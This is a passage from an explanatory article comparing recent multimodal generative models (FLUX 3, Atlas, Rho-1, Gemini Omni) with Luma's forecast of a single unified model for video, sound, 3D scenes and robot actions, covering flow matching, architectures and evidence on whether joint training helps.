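Four other models come closer to Luma's forecast. Google started its Gemini Omni family in May, and Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 in July. World Labs, a company that builds models of 3D space, released Atlas in September, and Reka released Rho-1 in October.

| Model | Output | How it makes pixels | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 | Images, video, sound, robot actions | Flow matching | 20 seconds per clip |
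| Atlas | Images, video, 3D scenes | Autoregression combined with diffusion | One minute per clip; invents what its input pictures don't show |
| Rho-1 | Text, images, video, robot actions | Diffusion, in the same network that writes text | Research preview |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Video with sound | Unpublished | Ten seconds per clip before extension; trouble with complex motion and exact text |

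All three companies that have published their method kept diffusion or its close relative, flow matching. A flow model learns from mixtures of noise and real material. For a real frame y, random noise ε and a number t between 0 and 1, the mixture is

xₜ = (1 − t) · ε + t · y

The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict y − ε, the direction from the noise to the frame. To generate a new frame, it starts with pure noise and takes a series of small steps in the direction it predicts.

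World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) calls its model a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer", and Radiance Fields' *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* adds that it is a rectified flow model, the type that learns from these straight-line mixtures. Combining autoregression with diffusion keeps the product formula that describes Uni-1 but replaces single tokens with larger blocks, such as a whole picture or a stretch of video. Such a model works on all the positions in a block together, as LLaDA2.0-Uni does. Reka's Rho-1 does this in eight passes, but each pass processes the whole block, so this saves less computing than the number of passes suggests.

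Reka's Rho-1 is the clearest example of what Luma's single-model design might look like with video. In Reka's demonstration, a user asks for a picture of a red-and-white lighthouse, then for a box around it, a drone shot flying towards it, and the same shot in a snowstorm. Finally, the user asks what changed between the two videos. One network with 19 billion parameters handles every request without calling another model, and it keeps each result in its context for the next request. Reka argues, much as Luma does, that pipelines add delay at handovers and give each specialist model only a narrow request.

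Rho-1 also makes a mistake in the demonstration. Its written reasoning about the last question describes the first video as sunny "with falling snow", though its final answer correctly leaves out the snow. Sharing one context evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will interpret its own output correctly.

A single network can still have specialised parts. In Rho-1, one stream processes text and finished pictures, and another processes the picture or clip being generated. The two streams share attention, and a separate decoder turns the result into pixels. This closely resembles the arrangement that worked best for understanding in Wu and colleagues' experiments, where only images being generated used a separate branch.

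Google has revealed much less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a "transformer-based model", which could apply to either method, since Atlas is a transformer that uses diffusion. It also says Omni combines Gemini's intelligence with Google's "generative media models", but doesn't make clear whether those became one network.

Luma could still extend Uni-1 without diffusion. In 2024, the Beijing academy's Emu3 generated video by predicting tokens alone. But the newer models' developers preferred a different way of generating pixels, which suggests that extending the design takes more work than "naturally" implies.

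### Sound, robots and worlds to walk through

Sound and actions are easier to add than video because they involve much less data. Perhaps eight numbers can describe the position of a robot arm with seven joints and a gripper at a given moment, while a single 720p frame contains about 2.8 million. The difficulty is linking the sound or actions to the video, so that a voice matches the speaker's lips or a gripper closes when it reaches the part.

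FLUX 3 generates video clips with speech and sound effects. Black Forest Labs has tried two ways of adding robot actions. It trained FLUX 3 itself to predict them, and it worked with the company mimic robotics on a version called FLUX-mimic. In FLUX-mimic, a small extra network converts FLUX 3's internal features into movements while the larger model predicts video. This still involves passing information from one network to another, but the features carry far more of it than a written description would.

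Black Forest Labs says robots running FLUX-mimic "have been tested and deployed at Audi". A companion post from the same day says only that Audi's production tasks serve as a test, so it is unclear how much regular work the robots do. Luma's lab had no comparable robot when it launched.

Atlas comes closest to the world simulators in Luma's forecast. Every picture in its context has a position in 3D space, so a user can choose an exact camera path through the scene. Given a single ground-level photograph of a garden, Atlas recreated the garden but made up the buildings around it. When World Labs added photographs of the cottage and the main house, the model placed those correctly too. World Labs' *Research & Insights* gives 5 November as the date of a real-time version that users can explore, and 12 November as the date of Atlas's general release. By then World Labs was joining the chipmaker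 AMD, whose venture arm is also an investor in Luma.

Gemini Omni has the broadest goal, to "create anything from any input", but so far it makes only one kind of media. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, standalone image and audio output will follow "in time". Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a newer version, Omni 1.2 Flash, updated on 5 November, and a separate Nano Banana model for images. The menu on Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page also lists Veo (video), Lyria (music), Genie (interactive worlds) and Gemini Robotics separately. Google has the money to merge these models, but for now it sells a unified model alongside the specialized ones.

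### Did joining the media improve the results?

Luma's thesis is that learning several tasks together makes a model better at each one than separate training would. Showing that one model can do them all is not enough to confirm this.

The most relevant measurement comes from Black Forest Labs. When it added robot actions to FLUX 3's training, human ratings of the model's videos fell by up to 10%, then returned to their old level after 3,500 training steps. This is good evidence that one network can take on a new task without lasting damage. But 3,500 more steps on video alone might have raised the ratings above that level, in which case adding actions did limit video quality. The company also measured a benefit from Self-Flow, its method for improving a generator's internal representations during training, but that test compared two training methods rather than training on one medium with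 training on several.

Black Forest Labs also compared FLUX 3 with other video models, in tests it calls preliminary. FLUX 3 won 93% of comparisons with Luma's Ray3.2, equivalent to an Elo gap of about 450 points. This is some evidence for the single-model design that Luma advocates, but the test used clips with audio, which Ray3.2 tends to lack, and FLUX 3 may simply be a larger or newer model. FLUX 3 won only 52% of comparisons with Gemini Omni Flash and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, a lead so small that it would take about 2,400 comparisons to rule out chance.

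World Labs makes the strongest claim for a general model over specialists, reporting that Atlas, often with only two or three input pictures, outperforms the best models trained solely for 3D reconstruction. This result fits Luma's thesis, since Atlas also learned from text, images and video. But World Labs could also have achieved it by using more data and computing than the makers of the specialised models.

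Experiments on smaller models suggest that training everything together is a better idea than making everything share the same parts. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Xu (2026) compared models trained from scratch on the same data with the same total compute. A vision encoder that learned alongside the language model did as well as one trained beforehand, which supports joint training. But a model with no dedicated vision parts was worse at understanding pictures, even when Xu enlarged the rest of the network to make up for the missing parameters. The vision parts worked about equally well in front of the main network or inside its early layers.

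*Beyond Language Modeling* supports the same conclusion. It tested mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks and use only a few for each token. Some sub-networks came to specialise in text and others in vision without being assigned these roles. A unified video model from Luma could therefore keep words, pictures and sound in one context and still process them with different parts of the model, much as Rho-1 does.
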